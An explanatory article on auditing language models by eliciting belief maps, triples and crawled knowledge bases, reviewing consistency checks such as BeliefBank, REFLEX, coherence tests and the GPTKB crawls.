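# Asking Language Models for Maps of Their Beliefs as a Way to Audit Them

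## What a belief map is and what it is meant to show

A belief map is an explicit set of statements, and the relations between them, that a language model gives as its own view of a subject. A language model is an AI system that takes in text and produces text, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and other chatbots. Most people who want to know what a model treats as true ask it a question and read the prose it returns. A belief map presents the same content as separate claims, so that a person or a program can check each one. This is most useful to auditors, who examine a model for a developer, a regulator or a customer and want to find its errors before its users do.

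### How a language model answers a question

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, developers first run the network on billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. For text, the task is mostly to predict the next word or piece of a word. Developers then train the network further, using human feedback or problems whose answers a program can check, until it responds to requests the way they want. Nobody writes in a list of facts at any stage. What the model has learned about penicillin, for example, is spread across the weights in a form that a person can't look up.

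The network turns a question into patterns of numbers, called activations, which pass from layer to layer. The last layer gives a probability for each possible next word, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Many recent models write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before the final answer. With or without these steps, the reader sees one of the very many answers the model could have given, and the wording of the question affects which one.

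In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much rewording a question affects models' answers. They took factual and mathematical questions from four standard test sets, used a program to reword them, and discarded rewordings that changed the meaning. They then put the remaining questions to 13 models with random sampling turned off. Average accuracy typically changed by no more than five percentage points, but answers to individual questions were less stable. For up to 23% of questions, the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade across the rewordings, and up to 47% of the sets of equivalent questions received conflicting answers.

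Those models are from the GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3 generation, and newer ones may answer more consistently. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each gave the same moral verdict on both wordings of a scenario in at least nine of ten pairs. Ten pairs are too few to estimate a rate precisely, and a two-way verdict can change in fewer ways than an open answer.

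Even if a model's answers were perfectly consistent, they could leave its false beliefs undetected, which is a larger problem than inconsistency. A model could give the same correct sentence about penicillin every time and still believe something false about influenza that nobody thought to ask about. A prose answer contains what the question called for, arranged to read well, and a reader can't easily see what is missing.

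### Concepts, propositions and triples

Joseph Novak, an education researcher at Cornell University, had a similar problem when studying children. In the early 1970s his group interviewed many pupils to follow how their understanding of science changed. Novak and Cañas (2006) recall in *The Theory Underlying Concept Maps and How to Construct Them* that the researchers found it hard to pick out specific changes by reading the transcripts. The group drew on the psychologist David Ausubel's theory that people learn by fitting new ideas into a framework they already have. The researchers wanted to see that framework on paper, so they began drawing it in 1972.

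A *concept map* is a diagram whose nodes are concepts and whose labelled lines show how one concept relates to another. Novak and Cañas define a concept as a "perceived regularity in events or objects" that has a label, usually a single word such as "bacterium". Two concepts and the labelled link between them make a *proposition*, the smallest part of a map that can be true or false. A mapmaker starts with a focus question, lists perhaps 15 to 25 relevant concepts, arranges them from general to specific, and then draws and labels the links, including some between distant parts of the map.

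The labels matter because we can infer little about what a system represents from its concepts alone. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) gives the example of an AI system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active. The system could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to.

Novak and Cañas retell a case that shows what the method is good for. Interviewers asked 23 Harvard graduates, alumni and faculty members why there are seasons, and 21 of them could not explain it, though by Novak and Cañas's count a correct explanation needs only eleven concepts. A common error was to think that the Earth is closer to the sun in summer. A teacher could find this error more easily on a map, where it would be a single line from "distance from the sun" to "seasons", than in an interview, where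 it may come up within several minutes of confident talk about orbits.

A *triple* is a proposition written as subject, relation, object, such as "dog, has, tail". Researchers usually ask language models for triples because a list of them contains everything in the diagram except its layout. Belief maps also come in two forms that Novak's group did not use. In a *belief graph*, the nodes are whole statements, each true or false, and the links are rules of inference or measured dependencies between them. A *crawled knowledge base* is a large set of triples that researchers gather by asking a model about one entity, then about every entity its answers mention, and so on.

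### An invented example

The following example is invented, and no model produced it. Suppose that someone asks a model for some basic advice about infections and influenza, and gets this:

> Penicillin and other antibiotics cure many infections by killing the bacteria that cause them. Influenza comes from a virus, and most healthy people recover from it within a week or two. Older people, and anyone with a very high fever, should see a doctor, who can choose the right treatment.

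Nothing in the paragraph is false, and most readers would be satisfied with it. An examiner then gives the same model five concepts (antibiotic, bacterium, virus, influenza and penicillin) and asks it to list every link between them that it considers true. The model returns five triples.

| Link | Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | penicillin | is a kind of | antibiotic |
| 2 | antibiotic | kills | bacterium |
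| 3 | antibiotic | has no effect on | virus |
| 4 | virus | causes | influenza |
| 5 | antibiotic | treats | influenza |

Link 5 contradicts links 3 and 4 taken together. If a virus causes influenza, and antibiotics have no effect on viruses, then antibiotics do not treat influenza. The prose answer mentioned all five concepts but used the phrase "the right treatment" instead of stating how antibiotics and influenza are related.

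The map alone doesn't establish that the model holds a false belief. "Treats" is a loose word, and link 5 might be a clumsy record of the fact that doctors give antibiotics to some influenza patients who develop bacterial pneumonia. The request may also have caused the error, since a model that has to relate five concepts may link a pair it would otherwise have left alone. Asking the model directly, in plain prose, whether antibiotics treat influenza might have produced a correct "no" with far less effort.

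### What an auditor wants from a map

The most obvious advantage of a belief map is that an examiner can see which pairs of concepts the model left unlinked. Five concepts make ten pairs, of which the invented model linked five and left five blank. A paragraph has no such blanks to inspect. A map of the size that Novak and Cañas recommend, 15 to 25 concepts, has between 105 and 300 pairs. Chalmers describes a much more ambitious system, called "thought logging", that would record all of an AI system's most relevant attitudes over time, including its goals and probabilities as well as its beliefs. A belief map records only the beliefs that the model will state.

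Auditors also want to compare different models, or two versions of the same model. Prose answers from two systems differ in length, emphasis and tone, so someone has to judge which differences reflect a difference of opinion. If both systems receive the same concepts and the same choice of relations, their triples can be compared row by row.

Then there are contradictions, which a program can find without a human reader. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, showed how, using simple statements about animals and plants. They wrote down rules such as "if X is a bird, then X is not a fish", and collected a model's true-or-false answers. A rule applies when the model accepts its condition, and the model violates the rule when it then rejects the conclusion. Their measure of inconsistency is a fraction:

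inconsistency = number of violated rules ÷ number of rules that apply

A model that accepts both "a swallow is a bird" and "a swallow is a fish" adds one to both the numerator and the denominator. For the antibiotic map, the rule would be that a drug with no effect on a disease's cause does not treat the disease. The rule applies once, and the model violates it.

The check has limits. Someone must supply the rules, and this one is only roughly true, since painkillers treat a headache without treating its cause. A clash also doesn't show which link is wrong, and a model can remove the clash by becoming more mistaken. If link 3 read "antibiotic kills virus", the map would pass the check but be less accurate, so an auditor needs to test consistency and accuracy separately.

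### Three meanings of "belief"

Chalmers sets out the standard philosophical account, in which a belief is the attitude of taking a proposition to be true. He adds that a belief can be active at a given moment or stored and idle. In a neural network, the activations would encode an active belief, and the weights would hold a stored one. People who study language models use the word "belief" in three different ways.

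- **What the model says when asked.** Kassner and colleagues take this as their starting point, and expect a believer to give the same answer to different paraphrases and correct answers about what follows from it.
- **What the activations encode.** On this reading a model believes a statement if its internal state represents the statement as true, which researchers test with probes, small classifiers trained on the activations.
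- **What best predicts the model's conduct.** Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat a belief as a hidden quantity that an observer infers from some of a model's responses and uses to predict the others.

A model's actions can contradict what it reports. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model steer through a small grid of walls, drawn in text, to reach a goal. In three failures they examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction but moved that way anyway. These illustrative cases show that this can happen, but not how often.

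A model's answers can conflict even between two verbal tasks. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model to accept a false law of gravity, in which the force weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, yet could identify it as an error when asked to criticize a text that contained it. A map drawn from that model might have shown either law, depending on how the examiner worded the request.

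### Reliability and validity

Two terms from educational testing help define what would count as success. *Reliability* is how consistent a measurement is across raters, occasions or repeated runs. *Validity* is how well the evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of what it is said to measure. A bathroom scale that gives the same figure three times in a row is reliable. There is good evidence for reading that figure as body weight, but very little for reading it as physical fitness. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American Educational Research Association and two other bodies, therefore tre
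s validity as a property of how scores are interpreted for a particular use, not of the test itself.

A belief map is reliable if the same model, asked again, gives largely the same links. Its validity depends on what the auditor wants to conclude. An auditor needs little more than the triple to conclude that a model will state that antibiotics treat influenza, but needs evidence about how the model responds to patients to conclude that it will advise one with influenza to take penicillin. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a test of whether a model acts on the beliefs it states as probabilities. If the stated probability is the one behind the model's choices, an observer who knows it should learn nothing more about the true outcome from seeing the choice.

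### The question and four views of it

Researchers disagree about whether a belief map shows what a model believes better than ordinary prose with no required structure. Supporters of maps think it does, because a model that must state each link separately reveals commitments it could leave unstated in prose. Researchers who have worked with students' concept maps since Novak would answer that a map is a test like any other. Its results depend on the task and the scoring method, so anyone who uses it must first show what the results mean. A third group distrusts anything a model says about itself and would read its beliefs from its activations. A fourth holds that a model's beliefs show in its behavior, and that a map is useful to the extent that it helps predict what the model will do.

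## The case for maps of linked statements

An auditor who asks a model separate questions has to know the right answers to mark them. Supporters of belief maps argue that links between statements reduce this need, because even an auditor who doesn't know the subject can tell from a contradiction that at least one answer is wrong. Links also show the reasons behind an answer. Suppose two models advise against penicillin for influenza, one because a virus causes influenza and the other because penicillin is too weak to cure it. Their answers match, but the second model may well recommend a stronger antibiotic. An auditor who has found one false belief also needs to know which other answers depend on it, and a list of separate answers doesn't show this.

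Researchers developed this idea in three systems between 2021 and 2023. In the first, they supplied the links between statements themselves. In the second, they found the links by altering a model, and in the third, they asked the model for the links.

### BeliefBank and the consistency score

Kassner and colleagues designed BeliefBank, a memory that stores and corrects a language model's answers. They used a question-answering model called Macaw and recorded each yes-or-no answer as a sentence, a label and a strength between 0 and 1, such as "a poodle is a dog", true, 0.9. The links between sentences are constraints, such as "if X is a dog, then X has a tail". Each constraint has a weight, the penalty for breaking it. They drew 2,612 constraints from ConceptNet and WordNet, two public databases of everyday facts and word meanings. They applied these to 85 animals and plants, which gave 12,525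 statements with known answers.

Their consistency score is one minus the inconsistency fraction defined earlier, which is the share of applicable constraints that the model violates. Suppose we use three constraints for the invented antibiotic map, with X standing for a disease, and the model denies that a bacterium causes influenza.

| Constraint, with X = influenza | Applies? | Violated? |
|---|---|---|
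| If a virus causes X, antibiotics do not treat X | yes | yes |
| If a virus causes X, a bacterium does not cause X | yes | no |
| If a bacterium causes X, antibiotics treat X | no | – |

Two constraints apply and the model violates one, so its consistency is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. The score would be 0 if only the first constraint applied, and above 0.95 if twenty more applied and the model obeyed them all. The score therefore means little without the list of constraints. A model could also score well by denying every statement, since few constraints would then apply. Kassner and colleagues discouraged this by adding weaker constraints in the reverse direction, such as "if X has a tail, then X is a dog or a cat or another animal with a tail".

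BeliefBank then repairs the answers with a MaxSAT solver, a program that looks for the set of true and false labels with the lowest total penalty. Reversing one of the model's answers adds a penalty roughly equal to the strength of that answer. Suppose the model's answers give "a virus causes influenza" a strength of 0.95 and "antibiotics treat influenza" a strength of 0.6, and the first constraint has a weight of 0.9. Leaving the contradiction in place adds a penalty of 0.9, rejecting the virus statement adds 0.95, and rejecting the antibiotics statement adds 0.6, so the solver rejects the antibiotics statement. If the two strengths were swapped, it would reject the virus statement instead.

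Macaw's raw answers were 72.5% consistent and scored 69.3 on F1, an accuracy measure that penalizes both missed truths and accepted falsehoods. The solver raised consistency to 96.0% and F1 to 85.8. Most of Macaw's errors were false acceptances. It accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. For instance, it accepted that a poodle is a bathroom, and that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. An auditor who had asked only about true statements would have found Macaw about 98% accurate.

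### Links found by changing the model

BeliefBank's constraints describe how the world works, not how Macaw connects ideas. In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) looked for connections in the model itself. They adjusted the model's weights until its answer to one statement flipped, then tested the altered model on all the other statements. They drew an arrow from the edited statement to each statement whose answer had changed. Repeating this for every statement produced what they called a belief graph.

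The model was RoBERTa-base, a small network of about 100 million parameters (adjustable weights) that the researchers had trained to judge claims true or false. They used statements from FEVER, a collection of general factual claims, and LeapOfThought, which pairs facts with their consequences, such as "a viper is a vertebrate" and "a viper has a brain".

| | FEVER | LeapOfThought |
|---|---|---|
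| Statements | 10,444 | 8,642 |
| Arrows | 1.88 million | 9.71 million |
| Share of all possible arrows | 1.7% | 13% |
| Update-transitivity | 66.6% | 24.4% |

Update-transitivity tests whether the arrows form sensible chains. If editing A changes B, and editing B changes C, then editing A should also change C. A logically consistent model would score 100% on these collections. When Hase and colleagues inspected parts of the graphs, they could see no reason why some statements were connected and others were not, and described the pattern as "essentially random". The model also did badly on a simple logical check. If it denied that a viper has a brain, it should also have denied that a viper is a vertebrate, but it followed this kind of rule only 16.5% of the time.

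A supporter of maps would say that no list of answers could have given these results. On FEVER, the most damaging 5% of edits each turned at least 211 correct answers into wrong ones, which anyone who plans to correct a model's beliefs would want to know. But the model uses the same weights for many statements, so an arrow may show only that the edit changed weights both statements share, not that the model bases one belief on the other. The results also come from a 100-million-parameter classifier from 2021, which is a poor guide to how beliefs are connected in a current model.

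### REFLEX: asking the model for its reasons

Two years later Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, had the model supply the links as well as the statements. Their system, REFLEX, starts from a multiple-choice question and builds a graph in five steps:

1. It turns each answer option into a statement, such as "heating ice will leave a puddle".
2. It asks the model for premises that would together imply the statement.
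3. It asks the model, in separate questions, whether each premise is true and whether the premises really do imply the statement, and records the model's confidence each time.
4. It adds the negation of each statement, with a rule that exactly one of the two is true.
5. It repeats the process for the premises, down to a fixed depth.

The result is a *factor graph*, a network with one kind of node for statements and another for the rules that connect them. An average question produced more than 350 nodes. Every possible assignment of true and false labels has a cost:

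cost = confidences of the answers it reverses + confidences of the rules it breaks

The probability of an assignment is proportional to e^(−cost), so the assignment with the lowest cost is the most probable, and a MaxSAT solver finds it. A BeliefBank constraint of the kind used above has a single condition, but a rule in REFLEX can have several, so one rule can express the antibiotic contradiction directly, with both of the map's links about viruses as conditions.

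The researchers ran REFLEX on Entailer, a model with 11 billion parameters, using 1,623 questions from three test sets.

| System and test set | Consistency, raw → repaired | Accuracy, raw → repaired |
|---|---|---|
| BeliefBank, animals and plants | 72.5 → 96.0 | 69.3 → 85.8 (F1) |
| REFLEX, EntailmentBank | 87.0 → 96.1 | 79.4 → 79.9 |
| REFLEX, OBQA | 88.2 → 95.9 | 74.0 → 75.0 |
| REFLEX, QuaRTz | 85.7 → 96.6 | 80.2 → 80.0 |

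Repair made BeliefBank's answers much more accurate but left REFLEX's accuracy almost unchanged. One likely reason is that people had checked BeliefBank's rules, whereas REFLEX's rules came from the same model that made the mistakes. Among 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong, the researchers traced about 30% to a missing rule, 30% to a false belief that the solver failed to correct, and 10% to a bad rule. One bad rule was that if some people don't mind not moving for an hour, and breathing is a kind of movement, then some people don't mind not breathing for an hour.

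The raw graph is more useful to an auditor than the repaired answers. Entailer accepted that heating ice makes it melt, that melting produces a puddle, and that these two facts imply that heating ice will leave a puddle, but it rejected that conclusion. An auditor who saw only the final "no" might conclude that the model lacked facts about melting ice, when it had every fact it needed and failed to combine them.

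### Asserted links and tested links

A link in REFLEX shows that the model answered "yes" when asked whether some premises imply a conclusion, but the model may never use that implication when it answers ordinary questions. An arrow in the graph by Hase and colleagues shows that one answer changed when the researchers changed another, whatever the model would say about the connection. Neither kind of link guarantees the other. A model might answer that the cause of a disease bears on its treatment, and still recommend antibiotics for influenza after a developer has corrected its belief about the cause. An auditor can ask for links to learn which arguments a model will endorse, but has to make a correction and check the model's answers to learn what that correction will do.

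Most auditors outside the developer can't edit a model's weights, but they can change its input. Kassner and colleagues tried this in 2021 with the model Macaw, which had answered that a swallow has gills. When they added its earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish to the prompt, Macaw reversed its answer about gills. Across the test, adding three relevant earlier answers to each question raised consistency from 72.5% to 81.0%. The added answers could also introduce errors. Given its own mistaken answer that a poodle is not a mammal, Macaw answered that a poodle is not a dog. Such a test shows that a model can follow a link between statements when someone points to it, but not that it does so unprompted.

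### Causal maps, one pair at a time

Researchers who study cause and effect often build a map by asking about every pair of variables in turn. *Large Language Models are Effective Priors for Causal Graph Discovery* (2024) contains a standard prompt for this, which gives the model three options. Adapted to the antibiotic example, it would read:

> Among these three options which one is the most likely true: (A) taking antibiotics affects how long influenza lasts; (B) how long influenza lasts affects whether someone takes antibiotics; (C) no causal relationship exists between the two.

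Option B is plausible, since people who stay ill for longer are more likely to get a prescription. But a model that believed both A and B would have to drop one of them. *CausalChat* (2024) describes a finer-grained method, in which GPT-4 rates a causal claim from 1 ("not significant") to 4 ("highly significant"). The method uses ten prompts for each pair of variables, covering both causal directions and the combinations of higher and lower values. GPT-4 gave a rating of 4 to the claim that a higher share of people in fair or poor health causes lower life expectancy.

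An auditor can also ask a model for the whole graph at once. In *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* (2025), the model is given a list of propositions and must pick out the related pairs, rate how consistent each pair is from 0 to 10, and return only the list of links. It is told to ignore whether the propositions are true, so the graph records which claims the model thinks fit together, not which ones it believes.

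Asking a model about one pair of items at a time tends to produce too many links. In *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors*, Verma, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) compared maps from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o with the accepted causal graphs for two standard test problems, Earthquake and Asia. The models found nearly all the true links but also asserted many that were not in the accepted graphs. On Asia, at the lowest randomness setting, only 24% of GPT-3.5's links and 42% of GPT-4o's were correct. Some of the extra links may arise because the question doesn't separate direct from indirect causes. If a burglary sets off an alarm and the alarm makes a neighbor phone, a model can reasonably answer that the burglary caused the call, but this counts as an error because the accepted graph shows only direct causes. The model also answers about each pair without regard to the others,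 so its answers can form a loop in which A causes B, B causes C and C causes A.

These results weaken the case for treating a link or a missing link in a pairwise map as a considered opinion. A model that says "yes" too readily, as Macaw did, will produce a map with extra links that come from the format. An auditor can estimate the size of this problem by including pairs of clearly unrelated statements and counting how many the model links.

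### Whether newer models still contradict themselves

Macaw, RoBERTa and Entailer are far weaker than current models, so their contradictions may no longer be typical. Recent tests mostly use probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels. They check for *coherence*, meaning that the probabilities a model gives to related statements obey the rules of probability. Like the consistency score, these checks need no answer key.

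The simplest check is whether the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, applied it to 480 pairs of questions about how to classify short texts. They used Qwen3.8-27B, an open model released in August 2026, with its reasoning mode turned off. When they measured the probability of "yes" as the model's next word, the sums missed 1 by an average of 0.293, and in 196 pairs the model leaned towards "no" for both the statement and its negation. When they asked the model to write out its probabilities, the average miss fell to 0.122 and the model more often leaned towards "yes" for both. So the contradiction depends partly on how the examiner reads the answer. Li and colleagues also cite a 2026 comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 passed this kind of check almost perfectly.

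In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) devised a check that covers many statements at once. They showed 15 models a stock's returns over 60 days and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in various ranges, using a separate session for each question. They then treated the probabilities as prices and computed the largest profit that a gambler could guarantee by betting against the model. A set of bets that wins whatever happens is called a Dutch book, and one exists only if the probabilities are incoherent.

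In one case a model assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to the two ranges combined, which should have been 0.7833, the sum of the other two. A gambler who bets a third of a unit on each separate range and a third against the combined one gains about 0.011 units whatever the outcome. Across the 15 models, the average guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B dates from August 2025 and was more coherent than newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so a later release date did not guarantee greater coherence. Irrelevant remarks, even one about a phone battery at 70%, made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent.

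The closest test to a belief map is one in which two statements are connected through a third that the model has to work out. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models short files of evidence. In one item, newspapers disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the model must judge from their records which of them are careful. The probability that the plant closes should equal a weighted average over the two possibilities for one of the papers:

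P(closes) = P(careful) × P(closes, if careful) + P(careless) × P(closes, if careless)

With the correct values this is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked for each probability in a separate session and compared the direct answer with the sum. The two differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger discrepancies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions, so they were not just variation between runs. Gemini and Haiku did worst when the evidence was in words instead of numbers and the claim joined several smaller claims through a shared person or organization. All seven models passed the simplest check, that the probabilities of all the possibilities add up to 1.

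The crude contradictions of 2021 have therefore largely gone from the strongest models, at least in these tests. Smaller models still produce them when asked in some ways, and several recent models are inconsistent when an answer depends on an unstated link. The newer tests score probabilities and use different statements, so no single figure measures the improvement. Perfect coherence is also too strict a standard, and the size of a violation is more informative than its existence. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), no model met all four coherence conditions exactly in more than 0.206% of cases in any subject area.

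The size of a discrepancy also matters to auditors because large discrepancies marked unreliable answers in Potash's test. When the direct answer and the sum were far apart, the direct answer's average error was between 2.2 and 4.8 times as large as when they nearly agreed. This is good evidence for the central claim of those who favor maps, that relations between answers can expose errors without an answer key. But consistent answers are not necessarily reliable. Li and colleagues point out that a model that gave each of three labels a probability of one third would pass all their checks while providing no useful information.

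### What repair removes

BeliefBank and REFLEX were built to improve answers by removing contradictions, which are what an auditor is looking for. If the solver deletes "antibiotics treat influenza" from the map, the auditor won't see the error there, but the unrepaired model may still repeat it to patients. Repair can also introduce errors the model never made. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver reversed this based on weak evidence, such as rats having tails and catching mice. REFLEX made a similar mistake when it reversed Entailer's correct answer that river deltas do not always provide fresh water.

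Causal maps can lose information in the same way. *Can LLMs Assist Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Causal Modeling?* (Shaposhnyk, Zahorska and Yanushkevich, 2025) used GPT-4o and Claude to map the causes of poor sleep. One model proposed links and the other checked them, confirming 10 of 12. The models also indicated that sleep and stress affect each other, as do stress and heart rate. The researchers wanted a Bayesian network, which cannot contain loops, so they kept only one direction for each pair. Anyone who read the finished map as a record of the models' beliefs would get those two relationships wrong.

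Supporters can reply that auditors should keep the raw answers and treat the repaired map as a separate document. Both systems make this easy, because the solver starts from a complete record of what the model said. The list of answers the solver reversed can then show the auditor which ones to check by other means, but the auditor should not use it to decide which answer is right. In Potash's test, the probability computed from a model's own linked answers was closer to the truth than its direct answer in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model, so replacing every direct answer with the computed one would have made answers worse more often than better.

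Keeping the raw answers does not help if the model has already made them consistent with each other. GPT-OSS-120B gave incoherent probabilities when Andrews and Sarkar asked for them in separate sessions, but the incoherence almost disappeared when they asked for all 14 in one request. Li and colleagues saw no such effect in Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, so the effect may not be general. But a request for a complete map gives the model every statement at once, so it can make its answers agree. An auditor who wants to know what separate users will be told should ask for each statement and each link in a fresh session, then assemble the map.

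## The case for crawling everything a model will assert

The systems in the previous section all depend on a person choosing the statements. Kassner and colleagues picked 85 animals and plants, and Potash wrote the files of evidence. Such tests miss any false belief that nobody thought to ask about. A group led from TU Dresden has tried to let the model choose instead. In their crawled knowledge base, GPTKB, the model's answers supply the subjects of later questions.

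### How the crawl works

Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, introduced the method. It first collects triples:

1. Put a seed entity in a queue. The researchers used Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who imagined something like hyperlinks in 1945.
2. Take the next entity from the queue and ask the model for facts about it as triples, including at least one that gives its class, such as "person" or "film".
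3. Ask the model which objects in those triples are named entities, such as people, places, organizations and works of art. Dates, numbers and descriptive phrases stay in the triples but don't enter the queue.
4. Add any new named entities to the back of the queue and return to step 2.

New entities join the back of the queue, so the crawl is *breadth first*, meaning it covers everything one step from the seed before anything two steps away. It reached MIT in one step, Alan Turing in two and Kyoto in three. The seed hardly matters, since almost any starting point soon leads to the same famous entities. The first crawl stopped after ten layers, when it had asked about 5.8 million entities and received facts about half of them.

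When the prompt gave no guidance on how many triples to return, the model returned a similar number for every subject, famous or obscure. The latest prompt suggests 25 to 50 or more for very popular subjects and perhaps 5 or 10 for others, and asks for an empty list if the model doesn't know the subject. Step 3 was added because early crawls strayed into translations and facts about words.

A second phase merges duplicates. The model invents relation names freely, and the first crawl produced 788,000 of them, including "instanceOf", "isA" and "InstanceOf" for the same relation. A program compares each name with all the more frequent ones, using a numerical measure of similarity in meaning. It merges the name into the closest match if their similarity exceeds a threshold:

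threshold = 1.4 × log(frequency of this relation) ÷ log(frequency of the most common relation)

The threshold stays between 0.75 and 0.95. The most common relation occurs about 3.1 million times, so the threshold is 0.95 for a relation that occurs 100,000 times, 0.86 for one that occurs 10,000 times and 0.75 for one that occurs 1,000 times. Rare relations therefore merge most easily. The program treats classes the same way.

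The group has since run two more large crawls. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to GPT-4.1, then one of OpenAI's strongest models. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) redesigned the merging for GPTKB 2.0, which the group released in August 2026.

| | GPTKB | GPTKB v1.5 | GPTKB 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
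| Model | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1, with GPT-5-mini |
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Cost of model calls | $3,500 | $14,136 | $6,992 |
| Running time | 27 hours | 18 days | 70 days |
| Triples an automated judge rated true | 31% | 75.5% | 92.8% |

The first two versions identify an entity by its name alone, so the city of Munich and the 2005 film *Munich* share an entry, while "Île-de-France" and "Île-de-France region" have separate entries. GPTKB 2.0 gives every entity an identifier and a one-sentence description. As each triple arrives, GPT-5-mini either matches its object to an entity already in the knowledge base or labels it as new. This greatly affects counts. Hu and colleagues found 365 eurozone members when they identified entities by name. GPTKB 2.0 has 30, and the correct number is 21.

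### Questions that only a count can answer

The researchers mainly argue that a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, can find only what its makers thought to ask about. They call this *availability bias*, a term from psychology for judging by what comes easily to mind. In *Epistemic Twins*, Razniewski, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) extend the criticism to research that traces a model's outputs back to its weights. With either approach, they write, "one must know what to look for to find it". They propose building an *epistemic twin* of each model, a large, human-readable approximation of its knowledge. The crawls contain many false statements, so the word "knowledge" is generous, and Hu and colleagues accept that "belief base" would be an equally good name.

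*Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano et al., 2025) reports several findings from GPTKB v1.5 that few people would have thought to test for. The years 1753 and 1758 occur far more often than neighboring years because Carl Linnaeus published his catalogs of plant and animal names then. GPT-4.1 had also memorized the names of tens of thousands of image files. Other results bear directly on an audit. A search for private information found one email address and two phone numbers in 100 million triples, and the phone numbers belonged only to organizations. Recorded deaths in 2024 fell to fewer than 20 from June onwards, which matches the training cutoff OpenAI gives for the model.

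Ghosh and colleagues also asked ChatGPT what it knew and compared its replies with counts from the knowledge base.

| Question | ChatGPT's answer | Count in GPTKB v1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| How many individual persons do you know? | None, or "millions to billions" | 1,200,692 |
| Do you know more males or more females? | More males | 1.16 females for each male |
| Do you know more about Chinese or Canadian entities? | Chinese | 3.29 Canadian for each Chinese |

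They mark the second and third answers as false. ChatGPT has no list of the people it can describe, so its answers are guesses based on what it has learned about the world and about chatbots. A count uses the answers the model gave when asked about each person separately.

The example about men and women is weaker than it looks. The count covers statements of gender, not people, and only about 22% of the persons in GPTKB v1.5 have one. If GPT-4.1 mentions gender more often for women, women could lead the count even if the model can describe more men. The figures for politicians suggest that this happens. Among those with a stated gender, women outnumber men by three to one, which is far from the real ratio in most countries. In the first GPTKB, the gender property had 15,000 female and 8,000 male values, but 47% of first names were male and 37% female. GPTKB 2.0, which comes from a different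 model, has 70,000 males and 34,000 females. That can't settle the question for GPT-4.1, but ChatGPT's answer may well have been right.

The comparison between Chinese and Canadian entities is sounder, because GPTKB v1.5 has about as many nationality statements as it has people. An auditor needs to know how often a property appears in the model's output at all before relying on any count of it.

### How many of the triples are true

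Nobody can check 100 million triples, so the researchers check samples. For the audit of GPTKB v1.5, Ghosh and colleagues took 100 triples from each layer of the crawl. They searched the web for each triple's subject and object together and gave the first five snippets to another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, which judged from them whether the triple was true, plausible or false. On average, it judged 75% true and 80.5% either true or plausible. Hu and colleagues also had people check 100 triples, of which 75% were correct and 14% wrong. The rest were mostly impossible to understand.

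Ghosh and colleagues contrast the 75% with GPT-4.1's score of 90.2% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and conclude that benchmarks make the model look more accurate than it is. But the two figures measure different abilities. MMLU covers subjects that students study and gives four options per question, so random guessing would score 25%. In the crawl, the model has to produce names and dates itself, often for obscure subjects. A good MMLU score is therefore a poor guide to how often a model's unprompted statements are true, though it can still be a fair measure of how well the model answers exam questions.

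Accuracy did not fall as the crawl moved away from the seed, even though fewer and fewer of the entities appeared in Wikidata, a large public database that volunteers maintain. Accuracy varied by subject, from 75.7% true for locations to 67.5% for sports.

To see what kinds of error the model makes, Ghosh and colleagues checked random triples by hand until they had 50 they couldn't verify.

- In 32, the subject was real but the object was wrong. One triple gave William McKinley, a president who died in 1901, as the current representative of an Ohio district.
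- In 9, the subject was ambiguous, obscure or nonexistent.
- In 9, the relation made little sense, probably because the merging program had combined it with a different one. The television series *Connections* "has method" tt0078588, which is its number in a film database.

On this small sample, the merging program rather than the model caused nearly a fifth of the errors.

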